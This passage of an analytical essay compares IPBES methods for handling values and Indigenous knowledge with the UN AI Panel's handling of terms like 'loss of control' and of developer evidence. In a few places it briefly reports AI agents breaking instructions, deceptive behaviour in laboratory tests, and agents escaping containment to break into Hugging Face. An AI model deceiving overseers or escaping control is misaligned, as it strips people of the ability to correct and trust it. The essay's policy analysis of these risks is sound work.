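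The summary left open what to do when values conflict. It can help a government weighing a mine against a sacred site to structure the discussion, but it doesn't provide a way to settle it. The summary also lists several "pathways" to a sustainable future, including the green economy and degrowth. Supporters of a green economy generally expect growth to continue in a cleaner form, while supporters of degrowth want rich economies to produce and consume less. Both groups can welcome a list that includes their pathway, but a finance minister can't follow both.

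The summary is also not neutral throughout. After declining to rank the life frames, Pascual and colleagues recommend reducing the dominance of values tied to individualism and materialism, especially market-based values. This is defensible, because governments have already agreed to biodiversity goals, and which values help to meet those goals is partly a factual question. Still, someone who puts incomes first would find that view respectfully included in the typology, then read a few pages later that its influence should be reduced. An author who wants to rank values can be more honest by saying which goal the ranking serves.

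### "AI", "catastrophe" and "loss of control"

The UN AI Panel has no equivalent of the IPBES conceptual framework. The panel's preliminary report defines AI but uses "catastrophic" and "loss of control" without defining them.

Eryk Salvaggio, the critic in Tech Policy Press who objected to Bengio's influence on the report, begins by tracing its definition of AI through earlier texts. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored "designed" in 2024. The UN AI Panel dropped it again, left out objectives altogether, and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". A few lines later it mentions people, but only as the source of the texts and images from which the systems learn. Salvaggio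 fears that governments will copy a definition that doesn't mention anyone building the machine, and so overlook who is responsible for it.

Salvaggio's history of the wording supports the worry about copying, because the OECD's 2023 text passed into European law. But the charge is too strong as a description of the whole report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a section to the handful of firms that build the leading models, and it attributes harm to information and democracy mainly to "design and deployment decisions", in a sentence that Salvaggio praises.

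Returning to the OECD's first wording would also cause a problem. If AI by definition pursues objectives that humans have set, it is hard to describe a system that pursues something else, and many of the experts worry about that possibility. The EU's formula avoids both problems, since "designed" implies a developer without implying that the design will work. Nobody on either side denies that people build these systems, so the Panel could adopt the word without conceding any point of fact.

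A second difficulty is that "AI" covers very different systems. The Panel finds the clearest benefits in systems built for one task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Many of its examples of harm involve general-purpose chatbots. To some extent, then, the benefits and risks come from different products, and a government could have much of the benefit without the risks. The report explains the distinction early on, but a reader who sees "the potential benefits of AI are enormous" in one paragraph and "AI development entails risks" in another may think that the benefits can't be had without the risks.

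"Catastrophic" is vaguer. The report's summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and illustrates them with malicious use of AI by novices in fields from fraud to biotechnology, though an engineered pandemic would do far more harm than ordinary fraud. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the Panel's mandate, so the Panel regards chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit where it concerns the military domain. It can assess a pandemic that a private group starts with AI's help, but not an equally harmful one that comes from a state's weapons programme.

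"Control" has at least four meanings in the report. An AI agent may break an instruction. A developer may be unable to withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A country may rely on foreign systems that it cannot inspect or adapt. And people may become unable to stop or correct very capable systems. The first already happens, and the Panel treats the next two as ordinary facts about how the technology spreads today. Only the last is a catastrophe in itself, and it hasn't happened. Two experts can therefore agree about every event so far and still disagree about whether "loss of control" has begun.

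The table applies the Values Assessment's method to these terms. It first separates their meanings, then distinguishes what evidence could settle from what the panel would still have to choose.

| Term | Meanings to separate | What evidence could settle | What the panel still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Systems built for one task; general-purpose models; finished products together with the firms that design and run them | Which kind of system produces which benefit or harm | Whether the definition mentions developers, and which systems the report is mainly about |
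| Catastrophe | Deaths on a very large scale; lasting collapse of institutions; many smaller harms that add up | How each could come about, and how likely it is | How much harm counts, over how long, and whether slow harms qualify |
| Loss of control | An agent breaks an instruction; a developer can't recall a model; a country can't inspect the systems it uses; people can't stop or correct powerful systems | Which have happened, how often, and whether one makes another more likely | Which of them should carry the name in a summary for governments |

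Filling in the middle columns would remove a lot of confusion with little effort. The last column is harder, because a panel can fill it in badly if it doesn't notice that it has a choice.

### Present harms against catastrophic ones

The sharpest dispute over the UN AI Panel's priorities is of this kind. Tucker and colleagues object that the report emphasizes catastrophe and gives the harms of existing systems "much thinner treatment".

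The report's layout only partly supports this. The Panel first presents its evidence under eight headings. The one on AI agents is mostly about loss of control and misuse, and the one on measurement touches on deception by AI models. The other six cover topics such as industry concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The summary's passage on risk opens with AI-generated images of child abuse and with deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, before turning to catastrophe. On the other hand, the Panel says that general-purpose systems are its main topic, and it covers discrimination by AI in only a few short paragraphs. Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the unexplained ranking is stronger, since the Panel says only that the report concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

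There is a reasonable case for giving catastrophic risk a prominent place, even ahead of harms already happening. A panel that ranked risks by documented damage would put an unprecedented catastrophe last until it occurred. The Panel calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it they may be too late. Some mistakes can't be undone, and a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh a certain harm of ordinary size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 million deaths amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Present harms also have more institutions to deal with them, at least on paper. Discrimination, for example, is already illegal in most countries.

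Each step of this argument can be challenged. An estimate of expected deaths is only as reliable as the probability behind it, and if a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected toll is 100 deaths. Laws against discrimination help little when, as the Panel itself reports, people can't find out how a system reached its decision about them. The people harmed by today's systems often have little power to draw attention to that harm, so an international panel may be one of their few chances to be heard.

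Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms is a question of fact, but neither Salvaggio nor Tucker and colleagues measured it. One could compare the two subjects' shares of official reports, research money and new laws over several years to see whether one falls when the other rises. It may well not, because the remedies overlap. Outside testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents would help both a regulator who worries about suicidal teenagers and one who worries about agents that ignore instructions.

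A panel can find out how much of such a dispute concerns values by asking members to suppose that they agree on the facts. For example, if two members disagree about whether the report should open with catastrophe, the panel can ask whether they would still disagree if both accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of it within 20 years. If not, their dispute is about probability, and they need better evidence or at least a record of their estimates. More evidence won't help if they would still disagree. They may differ over how much weight to give future people against present ones, or over whether a panel should speak first for those already harmed. The panel can report that difference to governments, which are responsible for weighing such values.

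### Where a typology hides the choice

The four life frames can be listed together because they don't exclude each other. A river can be a source of food, a home and a relative all at once. But it can't be true both that people will very probably keep control of advanced AI and that they very probably won't. If a panel wrote that "perspectives on loss of control include the imminent, the distant and the illusory", every member could sign, but governments would learn nothing from the sentence because it presents rival answers to one question as compatible perspectives. The experts Montana studied could accept a typology of models because a scientist may use different kinds of model at different times. Panel members who hold incompatible forecasts need another way to record them.

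A list can also obscure a conflict between values when the panel has to act on only one item. A summary can open with only one subject, and a chapter on catastrophic risk will leave out any risk below the threshold for "catastrophe." Suppose the panel set that threshold at a million deaths within a year. An engineered pandemic could qualify, but the slow ruin of elections in thirty countries could not, however bad its consequences. Members who care most about democracy would have lost an argument about values through a definition that looked technical. That might be fair if the panel thought another chapter suited the subject better. But the panel would need to publish the threshold, give its reason, and name the risks that a different threshold would have included.

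## How Indigenous and local knowledge entered the assessments

Once a panel has agreed on its terms, it must decide what to accept as evidence. Scientific panels usually prefer peer-reviewed journal articles. The climate panel's procedure still gives those articles priority, according to its report on a workshop about other kinds of knowledge (IPCC, 2026). In an assessment of nature, that preference leaves a large gap. People who have hunted, fished, herded or farmed in one place for generations know things about it that no scientist has studied. They mostly pass this knowledge on through speech, songs and shared work, so little of it reaches a journal.

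IPBES uses the term "Indigenous and local knowledge" to cover practices and beliefs as well as facts. *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues, 2014) says that in many regions this knowledge may be the only source on how people manage an ecosystem. IPBES therefore needed a way to use evidence that had never been peer reviewed without taking it on trust.

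### The multiple evidence base

One solution is to test local claims scientifically and keep those that pass. Tengö and colleagues call this "integration", because scientists judge a piece of another knowledge system by their own standards before adopting it. They cite researchers who tested traditional fishing poisons in the laboratory as a way to manage invasive fish, and who found that such testing can respect and empower the people involved. They see a place for integration, but object to making it a condition of entry for all local knowledge. The test may not suit the claim, in which case the assessment loses sound knowledge and the community loses its say over what that knowledge means.

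The multiple evidence base approach sets knowledge systems side by side. The people who hold each kind of knowledge judge it mainly by their own standards, and then everyone compares the results. Those standards can be demanding. At a workshop in Guna Yala, an Indigenous territory in Panama, participants described experiments, review by recognised experts, collective cross-examination and set ways of passing knowledge between generations.

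In an assessment, the approach has three stages. People from the different knowledge systems define the problem together, assemble the relevant knowledge from each system, then analyse it as a whole and look for gaps. This is less ambitious than full co-production, in which they would also generate and check new knowledge together from beginning to end.

Tengö and colleagues list seven published cases that fit the approach. In most of them, the two kinds of knowledge covered different scales. Inuit observers knew Arctic sea ice in fine local detail and could recall its past behaviour, while scientists mostly worked on a coarser scale and had shorter records. Reindeer herders in northern Sweden understood how grazing affected a whole landscape over many years, while ecologists had precise results from small plots over short periods. In British Columbia, a comparison of what fishers, fishery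 scientists and managers knew about the movements of fish found no contradictions. But Tengö and colleagues chose these cases as clear examples of the approach, so the list can't be used to estimate how often the two kinds of knowledge conflict.

When knowledge systems conflict, Tengö and colleagues want the assessment to report the contradiction openly. Three years later, Tengö, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Weaving knowledge systems in IPBES, CBD and beyond*, added that many contradictions disappear once people compare the scales of the observations. A hunter who says that geese are deserting one valley and a biologist who finds a stable regional population may both be right. Conflicts over what caused a change, or what to do about it, are harder to resolve.

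An early workshop on IPBES assessments had proposed treating the different knowledge systems as sources of "equally valid evidence". The phrase is easy to misread as a judgment about individual claims. Hunters and biologists can both have sound ways of learning about geese without all their claims being equally likely to be true. Plenty of published biology is wrong, and hunters can be wrong too.

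Judging each system by its own standards has a weakness, which is that outsiders often can't tell whether anyone applied them. A journal has editors and keeps a record of its reviews, but outsiders may not know whether several village elders examined a claim or an assessment team heard it from the one person used to talking to visitors. The 2014 paper warns that vocal local leaders can drown out other people. Its main safeguard is broad participation at every stage, which is expensive and has been difficult for IPBES.

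Researchers have also broadened the term "multiple evidence base". Tengö and colleagues defined their approach in contrast to integration, but *The use of multiple evidence base methods to enrich climate change research* counts integration as one of the multiple evidence base methods. Readers therefore still have to find out who checked what in a study that uses the label.

### What happened to the honey hunters' knowledge

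IPBES first tried to work with Indigenous and local knowledge in its assessment of pollinators, which governments approved in early 2016. Tengö and colleagues (2017) divide this work into five tasks and trace one group's knowledge from an Indonesian island to the summary for policymakers.

| Task | Meaning | What happened | Part played by the honey hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise | Put knowledge into a form that others can share | Eight honey hunters from four regions of Indonesia compared what they knew in a session on Belitung Island | They supplied the knowledge |
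| Translate | Make it understandable to people from other systems | Knowledge holders and researchers presented it jointly at a workshop in Panama in December 2014 | Knowledge holders helped to present it |
| Negotiate | Compare contributions and identify agreement and conflict | Chapter authors and specialists found seven practices that honey hunters share and that help bees | None |
| Synthesise | Write a common account for a particular purpose | The summary recognised practices that protect bees and recommended support for the related rights and land tenure | None |
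| Apply | Use the account in decisions and return it to the communities | The Convention on Biological Diversity took up the summary in December 2016 | They received the Panama report, but had no direct part in decisions |

On Belitung, the honey hunters explained that flowering signals the time to harvest, that a successful harvest requires particular songs, and that taboos forbid felling trees with nests in them. These are different kinds of claim. A botanist could check the flowering dates. The honey hunters are the best authorities on whether the taboo exists, but showing that an area with the taboo has more bees would take ecological evidence or very long observation. It is hard to imagine a test of the songs that both a honey hunter and an entomologist would accept.

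The chapter included taboos, sacred areas and spiritual ties between people and pollinators. According to Tengö and colleagues, the much shorter summary for policymakers kept the practices that protect bees and the rights connected with them. A discussion among eight people on an island therefore contributed to a text that governments approved, which was a considerable achievement. But the summary kept the material most useful to a conservation ministry. No honey hunter took part in that choice, though it may be the right one for a summary.

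Tengö and colleagues identify several causes. IPBES paid for some travel but had no money to help communities gather their own knowledge. Its timetable was very short, and researchers who had studied local knowledge mostly spoke on behalf of the people who held it. Two members of Tengö's team had been closely involved in the processes they were judging, which makes the team's criticism more convincing.

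For comparison, they describe how the Convention on Biological Diversity prepared a plan on customary uses of nature. Communities in five countries trained their own researchers, who gathered evidence through interviews, group discussions and village walks. Community representatives then took part in the meetings that turned the evidence into recommendations, and they commented on later drafts. The communities had far more influence than the honey hunters, but the process took almost ten years and they had to raise part of the money themselves. Scientists also joined late. An IPBES assessment has about three years, so it can't simply copy that procedure.

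SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* describes a dialogue that took the pollination assessment's findings back to some of its Indigenous contributors. The dialogue was held because they had played no part in writing the summary, though by then it was too late for them to change it.

### The procedure IPBES settled on

In 2017 member governments adopted a formal approach to Indigenous and local knowledge, with procedures for assessments and a mechanism for participation, according to *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature*. A task force with its own support unit now works across all assessments, so new teams of authors don't have to start from nothing. The task force organises dialogues and trains authors. Within an assessment, a liaison group of authors makes sure the chapters use this knowledge consistently.

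The Values Assessment, for example, held its first dialogue workshop in Paris in March 2019, while its authors were still framing it and could change its questions. The report of that meeting, *First indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop for the IPBES assessment* (Cariño, Figueroa and colleagues, 2019), lists nine participants as its authors. IPBES's report of the third workshop shows that participants were by then commenting on the draft summary for policymakers, which the honey hunters had never had the chance to do.

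These workshop reports also give assessment authors something to cite. Conversations are hard to cite, and readers can't look them up. IPBES publishes proceedings after the Indigenous participants have checked and approved the wording, and authors can then cite them like any other report published outside journals. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments*, a May 2026 briefing from a London research institute, lists this among the ways authors have worked around the usual rules of evidence.

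IPBES issues open calls for contributions, which people can answer with manuscripts, posters or audio recordings. Authors recruit Indigenous contributors to fill gaps in particular chapters, and communities can comment on drafts.

All of this is based on the principle of free, prior and informed consent. BES-Net, a UN-led network, wrote its *Practical guidelines on working with indigenous and local knowledge* for countries that run their own ecosystem assessments, but the guidelines closely follow the multiple evidence base. They explain each term of the principle. "Free" means nobody pressures or manipulates the community. "Prior" means researchers wait for the community's decision before they begin, and allow enough time for its customary way of deciding. "Informed" means people know the purpose, the duration, the likely risks, who will be involved and how they will share in any benefits.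 "Consent" includes the right to refuse.

Getting consent can be difficult. A community may own knowledge collectively, so one person's permission isn't enough, and an official leader may not be the person who holds the knowledge. Published sources are also difficult, because an anthropologist may have written down a ritual decades ago without asking anyone. BES-Net's guidelines suggest consulting the community about such material too. They also advise assessment teams to leave any checking of a community's knowledge to that community, to credit a whole community as author where appropriate, and to return data to the community with a digital copy.

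Consent can limit what readers can verify. IPBES and the IPCC have both committed to open data, and IIED reports that these commitments often conflict with Indigenous peoples' rules about who may see and interpret their knowledge. Biologists similarly withhold the exact locations of rare orchids from collectors. An assessment team can withhold details about a sacred site and state what kind of evidence it has, who checked it and why the details are missing. This tells readers that they have to trust the team on that point.

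The wide scope of the Global Assessment made it hard to include knowledge about particular places, since someone can know one river well without knowing about rivers in general. McElwee and colleagues reviewed the experience, and The Applied Ecologist's *How ecological assessments can benefit from engagement with Indigenous and local knowledge* (2020) summarizes their conclusions. They say that an assessment needs a deliberate framework from the start, contact with networks of people who hold different worldviews, and extra money and time. Money and time probably matter most, because the other steps depend on them. A dialogue needs interpreters and travel, and people who have reason to distrust researchers may not say much at a first meeting.

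In return, McElwee and colleagues expect a better understanding of how nature and culture shape each other, and new ways to track change through "biocultural indicators". One such indicator might record whether young people can still name the plants their grandparents used, which a count of the plants would not show.

### What the Values Assessment actually cited

In *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*, Guibrunet, González-Jiménez and colleagues (2024) checked how much difference these efforts made to the evidence in the Values Assessment. They drew a random sample of 1,682 documents, spread across all six chapters, from the 13,067 cited in the 2020 draft, to which authors later added few new sources. For each document they recorded the language, the type of source, the region it dealt with and where its first author worked.

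The people involved were unusually diverse. The 84 experts came from 47 countries and spoke 51 languages. Of these experts, 54 per cent had a degree in the social sciences, slightly more than earlier criticism of IPBES would suggest. About 160 people from more than 50 countries took part in the three dialogues. The call for contributions went out in six languages and brought in 420 items from 73 countries. A third of the contributors identified as Indigenous, and another 22 per cent as members of local communities.

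The documents were much less diverse. In the sample, 96 per cent were in English and 2 per cent in Spanish. Three-quarters had a first author who worked in the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Of the documents about a particular place, 77 per cent dealt with that same group. Academic publications made up 90 per cent of the total and Indigenous contributions just under 1 per cent, or 118 documents in the assessment as a whole.

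That last figure probably understates the role of Indigenous knowledge. Guibrunet and colleagues classified documents by type, so an Indigenous scholar's journal article counted as academic, as did an anthropologist's book about a community's farming. The estimate also rests on only about 15 sampled documents. Still, no plausible correction would bring the figure close to the academic share. Classifying authors by where they work is also imprecise, since a Kenyan ecologist employed in Britain counts as Western, but the figure for English doesn't have this problem.

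Guibrunet and colleagues were co-chairs, authors and support staff of the assessment. They had reason to make it look good, so their unflattering numbers are credible. They also conclude, in line with earlier research, that a diverse team does not by itself produce diverse sources.

How authors searched considerably affected what they found. The assessment included 29 literature reviews. Those with fixed search terms and filters mostly found academic work, while looser searches by experts found more from Africa and Latin America. Direct invitations, including the open call, brought in far more Indigenous and government documents and more languages. They also brought in a larger share of documents on Latin America, 12 per cent against 5 per cent overall.

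A more systematic search isn't always fairer. A fixed search makes it harder for authors to pick their favourite studies, but it also reproduces whatever the database leaves out. Asking experts what they know can fill those gaps, but it makes picking favourites easier. One group of researchers found a good compromise when they looked for ideas about living well with nature. They collected more than 20 terms, such as *Buen Vivir* from South America and *Ubuntu* from southern Africa, partly by asking people at the dialogues, and then searched the literature for those terms. Local people's knowledge improved the search, and other researchers could still repeat it.

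The assessment's third chapter, on methods of valuation, had its own Indigenous and local knowledge team, whose members were Indigenous scholars and specialists from the global South. Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba (2025) describe their work on the team in *Making Room for Meaningful Inclusion of Indigenous and Local Knowledge*. They regard their participation as evidence of the value of including Indigenous people, but want future assessments to involve communities actively, along with their "ancestral wisdom". Huambachano had been one of nine named authors on the Paris workshop report, so at least one person moved from the early dialogue into the writing. However, only two of the 84 main experts and 12 of the more than 200 contributing authors identified as holders of Indigenous and local knowledge.

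### Criticism and proposals for reform

People who have worked on these assessments have several complaints about them. The IIED briefing draws on interviews with nine IPBES and IPCC authors, all with experience of Indigenous knowledge. Nine interviews can't show how common a problem is, and people who chose to work on Indigenous knowledge presumably care about it more than most, but they have firsthand knowledge of the process.

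The first complaint is about timing. If Indigenous contributors arrive after others have fixed the outline, they can add a box or an example but can't change the questions, and their involvement becomes tokenistic. The IPBES workshops on framing address this problem. IIED's interviewees also found that Indigenous knowledge is more likely to appear throughout a report when Indigenous people take part in scoping.

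Scientists may also pick facts from a community's knowledge and lose the rules and relationships that give it meaning. For example, a summary can present the honey hunters' taboo as a conservation measure, although people may observe it for reasons that have little to do with bee numbers. If a government then copied the measure without those reasons, people might not obey it.

Some critics regard the exchange as extraction, in which communities supply knowledge and scientists get the credit. Kyle Whyte, an Indigenous philosopher who addressed the IPBES Plenary in 2023, takes a more moderate view. In Future Earth's *Indigenous Inclusion in Science-Policy*, he argues that taking part must clearly benefit both knowledge holders and the communities they answer to. IPBES doesn't pay its scientific authors either, but an unpaid professor usually still has a salary and gains a publication, while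 a fisher who attends a workshop may lose a week's income. Naming participants as report authors gives them credit but doesn't replace lost earnings.

The dependence on written English is the hardest criticism to answer, given the figures for the Values Assessment. Guibrunet and colleagues acknowledge that even responding to the call for contributions required one of the six official UN languages. Better searching would help only up to a point, because it can't find studies that nobody carried out. *Knowing And Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026), a critique connected with a later IPBES assessment, argues that research priorities reflect dominant interests in science, the economy and society. If so, the published record will lack much of what the officials who rely on it also don't know.

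Governments nominate most IPBES experts, but many governments don't prioritize nominating or paying for Indigenous experts, according to IIED. Visa rules also keep some people away from meetings.

Despite all this, Stott and colleagues called the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge "a major success" in their 2025 review, and gave much of the credit to the task force and its support unit. They also found that participation remained unequal. They recommended involving communities when IPBES plans an assessment and chooses its authors, and helping their representatives prepare for and take part in Plenary sessions. The praise is fair by comparison with other panels. The IPCC admits that it has been "less systematic" than IPBES, and in February 2026 it brought 43 people to Reading, in England, to discuss how to catch up, though their recommendations are not binding. But the Values Assessment's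 sources are strong evidence that inclusion in IPBES has fallen short of equal treatment of knowledge systems.

The fast-track assessments could also undo some of the progress. Stott and colleagues heard concerns about the assessments' short timetables and reduced opportunities for review. Tengö and colleagues had already listed very short timetables among the weaknesses of the pollination assessment.

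Most of the 2026 proposals deal with synthesis, the stage at which the honey hunters disappeared from the process. In *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments*, Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues (2026) combined a review of the literature on synthesis with their experience of three IPBES assessments. They found little guidance on how to condense several kinds of knowledge into a few messages without losing most of the variety. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say* presents the study as advice for the second Global Assessment, which has just begun and will have a chapter on different knowledge systems.

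The study suggests publishing "minority/majority messages", so that a summary can include a view that most participants don't share. It also suggests framing analysis, which here means examining how each group defines the problem before arguing about the answer. The study also calls for institutions that Indigenous people help to govern, attention to historical trauma, and money for communities to use their knowledge for their own purposes. Minority messages would be the easiest of these to try, but the Plenary would have to approve them, and a government that dislikes what an Indigenous group says about land rights can object to the sentence.

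IIED addresses its proposals mainly to the IPCC. It wants Indigenous participation from the scoping stage and a permanent, funded body like the IPBES task force. It also suggests commissioning special issues of journals before the cut-off date for literature, so that Indigenous evidence is available in a form that authors can cite. A similar approach worked in the IPCC's last major assessment. Some of its lead authors produced a separate compendium of Indigenous and local knowledge, with the contributors' consent and under the contributors' names, and the assessment cited it.

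Organised outside pressure can also help. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, an observer at the IPCC, submitted review comments, wrote letters and approached government delegations. The IPCC then began to treat Indigenous knowledge and local knowledge as separate categories. The distinction matters to Indigenous peoples because they hold collective rights that a fishing village or a farming district may not have. IPBES still usually combines the two.

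IIED's most doubtful proposal comes from interviewees who want Indigenous contributing authors to have "complete autonomy" over their texts, including the replies to reviewers. The worry behind it is reasonable, because a lead author who doesn't understand a passage can easily edit out its meaning. But review does little good if nobody can insist on a change. Appointing some review editors with Indigenous expertise would protect contributors from clumsy editing and still leave someone to question the basis for their claims.

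### The claim about 80 per cent of biodiversity

For about twenty years, UN agencies, campaigners, journalists and scientists repeated that 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity is found in Indigenous peoples' territories. In a 2024 *Nature* comment, *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues showed that the figure has no basis. Three of the 13 authors identify as Indigenous. Two others, Eduardo Brondízio and Pernilla Malmer, had helped write the 2014 paper on the multiple evidence base.

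A search of two large literature databases for combinations of "Indigenous", "80%" and "biodiversity" found 348 documents claiming that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous territories. Of these, 186 were peer-reviewed journal articles. Only two documents in the search questioned the claim.

The earliest version they found was in a 2002 UN report, which gave no source. The claim most likely came from a chapter in a 2001 encyclopedia, which stated that one or more Indigenous peoples live in nearly 80 per cent of the world's 136 land ecoregions. An ecoregion is a large area with characteristic plants and animals, and it would count towards that total even if only one small group lived in one corner of it. The statement was about where people live, not what share of species lives alongside them. In 2009 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization cited the chapter as the source for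 the claim about biodiversity.

A 2008 World Bank report did the most to spread the figure among academics. It cited a different publication, in which the closest statement was that seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines had maintained over 80 per cent of their original forest. The same global statistic had therefore been attributed to two unrelated facts, one about ecoregions and one about seven communities.

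Nobody could have calculated the figure properly. Biodiversity includes variety within species and among ecosystems as well as the number of species, so it doesn't divide into units to add up. Even a count of species would fail, because scientists have yet to describe millions of them and don't know where most of the known ones live. Records are especially poor for Indigenous lands.

The multiple evidence base gave no reason to exempt this figure from checking. A community can judge what it knows about its own forest by its own standards, but the share of the world's biodiversity that lies in Indigenous territories is a global statistic that no community could learn from its own forest. The figure's supposed sources were an encyclopedia and reports by international organisations, so anyone who checked it was testing the work of those organisations. Some Indigenous leaders had already said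 that they avoided endorsing it. In Forest Peoples Programme's *The central roles played by indigenous peoples in biodiversity conservation* (2024), Malmer called for a "truthful, multiple evidence-based approach" to the subject, and evidently saw no conflict between being truthful and using multiple kinds of evidence.

Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues thought the false figure could harm the people it was supposed to help. Opponents could use it to discredit sound research, and its precision implied that scientists had finished measuring nature on Indigenous lands, leaving little for Indigenous knowledge to add. The better-supported figures are still impressive. Indigenous peoples manage or have rights over more than a quarter of the world's land surface, including at least 37 per cent of its remaining natural land. Their lands contain more than a third of the world's intact forest landscapes,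 and about 60 per cent of the land mammals with reliable habitat data have more than a tenth of their range on those lands.

Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepted the research behind the correction but objected to its published headline, "No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories". The accepted manuscript's title had put the possible harm to Indigenous peoples first. The published headline is accurate, but someone who reads nothing else could conclude that Indigenous territories matter little for biodiversity. A headline that included the 37 per cent figure would have corrected the old number and given people an accurate one to quote instead.

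## Admitting AI evidence from outside the journals

IPBES had to use evidence from outside the journals because communities pass on much of what they know by word of mouth, whereas an AI panel has to because its subject changes quickly and companies hold much of the best information. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), summarising a meeting of experts, warned that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research "rules out the most current proprietary information". But the panel would still need a rule for which outside sources to admit, because without one it would have no grounds for rejecting a press release.

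The UN AI Panel already uses a good deal of evidence from developers or people close to them. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel warns against developers assessing themselves, but bases its own claims about AI's abilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrects for this. The Panel does owe readers that explanation, but the label covers very different kinds of evidence. The Panel took its test scores from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles them, which is better than copying them from a company's announcement. Readers could tell such cases apart if the Panel recorded who wrote each test, who ran it and who decided to publish the result.

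### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Who controls access | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A result whose method other specialists have examined | The journal, and whoever owns the data or the model | It may describe models that people no longer use, and reviewers seldom rerun the experiment |
| Preprint (a paper posted before journal review) | New results within weeks | Its authors | Quality varies widely, so the panel has to do the checking |
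| System card (a developer's document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) | Tests on versions that outsiders never see | The developer | The developer picks the tests and the results to publish |
| Independent evaluation | Whether outsiders find what the developer found | Usually the developer | The scope may be narrow, and the evaluator may need the developer's goodwill next time |
| Incident report | That a failure can happen, and roughly how | The organisations involved, sometimes a regulator | It covers only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed |
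| Staff testimony | Decisions, ignored warnings, gaps between policy and practice | The employee, within the employer's confidentiality rules | One person saw only part of the company, and may have a grievance or a job to protect |
| Theoretical argument | What follows if certain assumptions hold | Anyone can read it | A neat argument can hide an untested assumption |
| Experience of affected people | Harms and failures that developers' tests miss | The people themselves | They may not know what caused the harm or how common it is |

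Even good published research may not apply outside the places it studied. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so a government elsewhere could easily mistake an American result for a general one.

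System cards have a different problem. Some leading developers restrict models that exceed a certain risk threshold, but each developer sets its own threshold, and no outside party is required to verify the result. A report that a model is below the threshold therefore depends on the company's policy as well as on the model.

Incident databases are useful for finding cases but unreliable for counting them. The OECD runs one that separates incidents from "hazards", where harm is credible but nobody has reported any. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) is a hazard under this rule, although deception in a laboratory may be more relevant to loss of control than many incidents that did cause harm.

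The entries can also be wrong or premature. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Its AI-generated summary names only GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and states that no customer data was stolen. Outside investigators later found that an unreleased model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face was still investigating whether the break-in had affected customers' data.

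Speakers of languages that AI serves badly can supply evidence that developers lack. Developers build and test their models in a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The UN AI Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also not fit local habits. A fraudster in East Africa might use AI to write messages in a local language and collect the money through mobile phones. An English-speaking tester might never think to try this. Someone who receives such messages can describe the scheme, and researchers can then measure how often the safeguards fail.

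### What carries over from IPBES

A panel can use part of the multiple evidence base, which has separate standards for each kind of knowledge. It can ask whether other researchers can rerun a preprint's experiment, whether a witness was in a position to see what they describe, and which assumptions a theoretical argument needs. But IPBES leaves much of the judging to the people who hold the knowledge. A panel can't let AI companies judge their own tests, because whether those tests are good enough is often in dispute, so people outside the company have to apply the standards.

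An AI panel can record the provenance of evidence much as IPBES does. The false figure about 80 per cent of biodiversity spread because writers cited one another without looking for the original measurement. AI research moves faster. One company's data can reach governments through a system card, a news story and an expert report within a month, and a panel that counts these as three sources makes the same mistake.

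IPBES also agrees on terms with people before using their knowledge. A panel could likewise agree in advance with a company on which questions the panel may ask, what the company may remove, and on what grounds. The panel should insist on the right to publish those terms, along with a list of what it requested and did not get. Otherwise, if the panel reports no problems, readers can't tell whether its investigation was too narrow to find any.

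Participants in IPBES workshops approve the wording of the proceedings before authors cite them. An employee or a victim of fraud needs a similar right, since a careless detail could identify them. A company needs only a limited right to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets or security risks by a set date, but it shouldn't be able to soften a conclusion. If the company still disagrees, the panel can print its objection.

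### Where the analogy with local knowledge fails

The honey hunters' knowledge came from generations of watching the same forests, while a company may have studied a new model for only a few weeks. The company has far more data than the honey hunters but hardly any experience of how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and the next model may behave differently.

The reasons for respecting secrecy also differ. Indigenous peoples hold collective rights over their knowledge, and requiring their consent protects them from outsiders, who have often taken it without giving anything back. The law protects companies' contracts and trade secrets, but these mostly shield a powerful organisation from competitors and critics. A panel should normally accept a community's refusal to share something, but if a company refuses, the panel should report the refusal and not repeat any reassuring claim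 that depends on the missing data.

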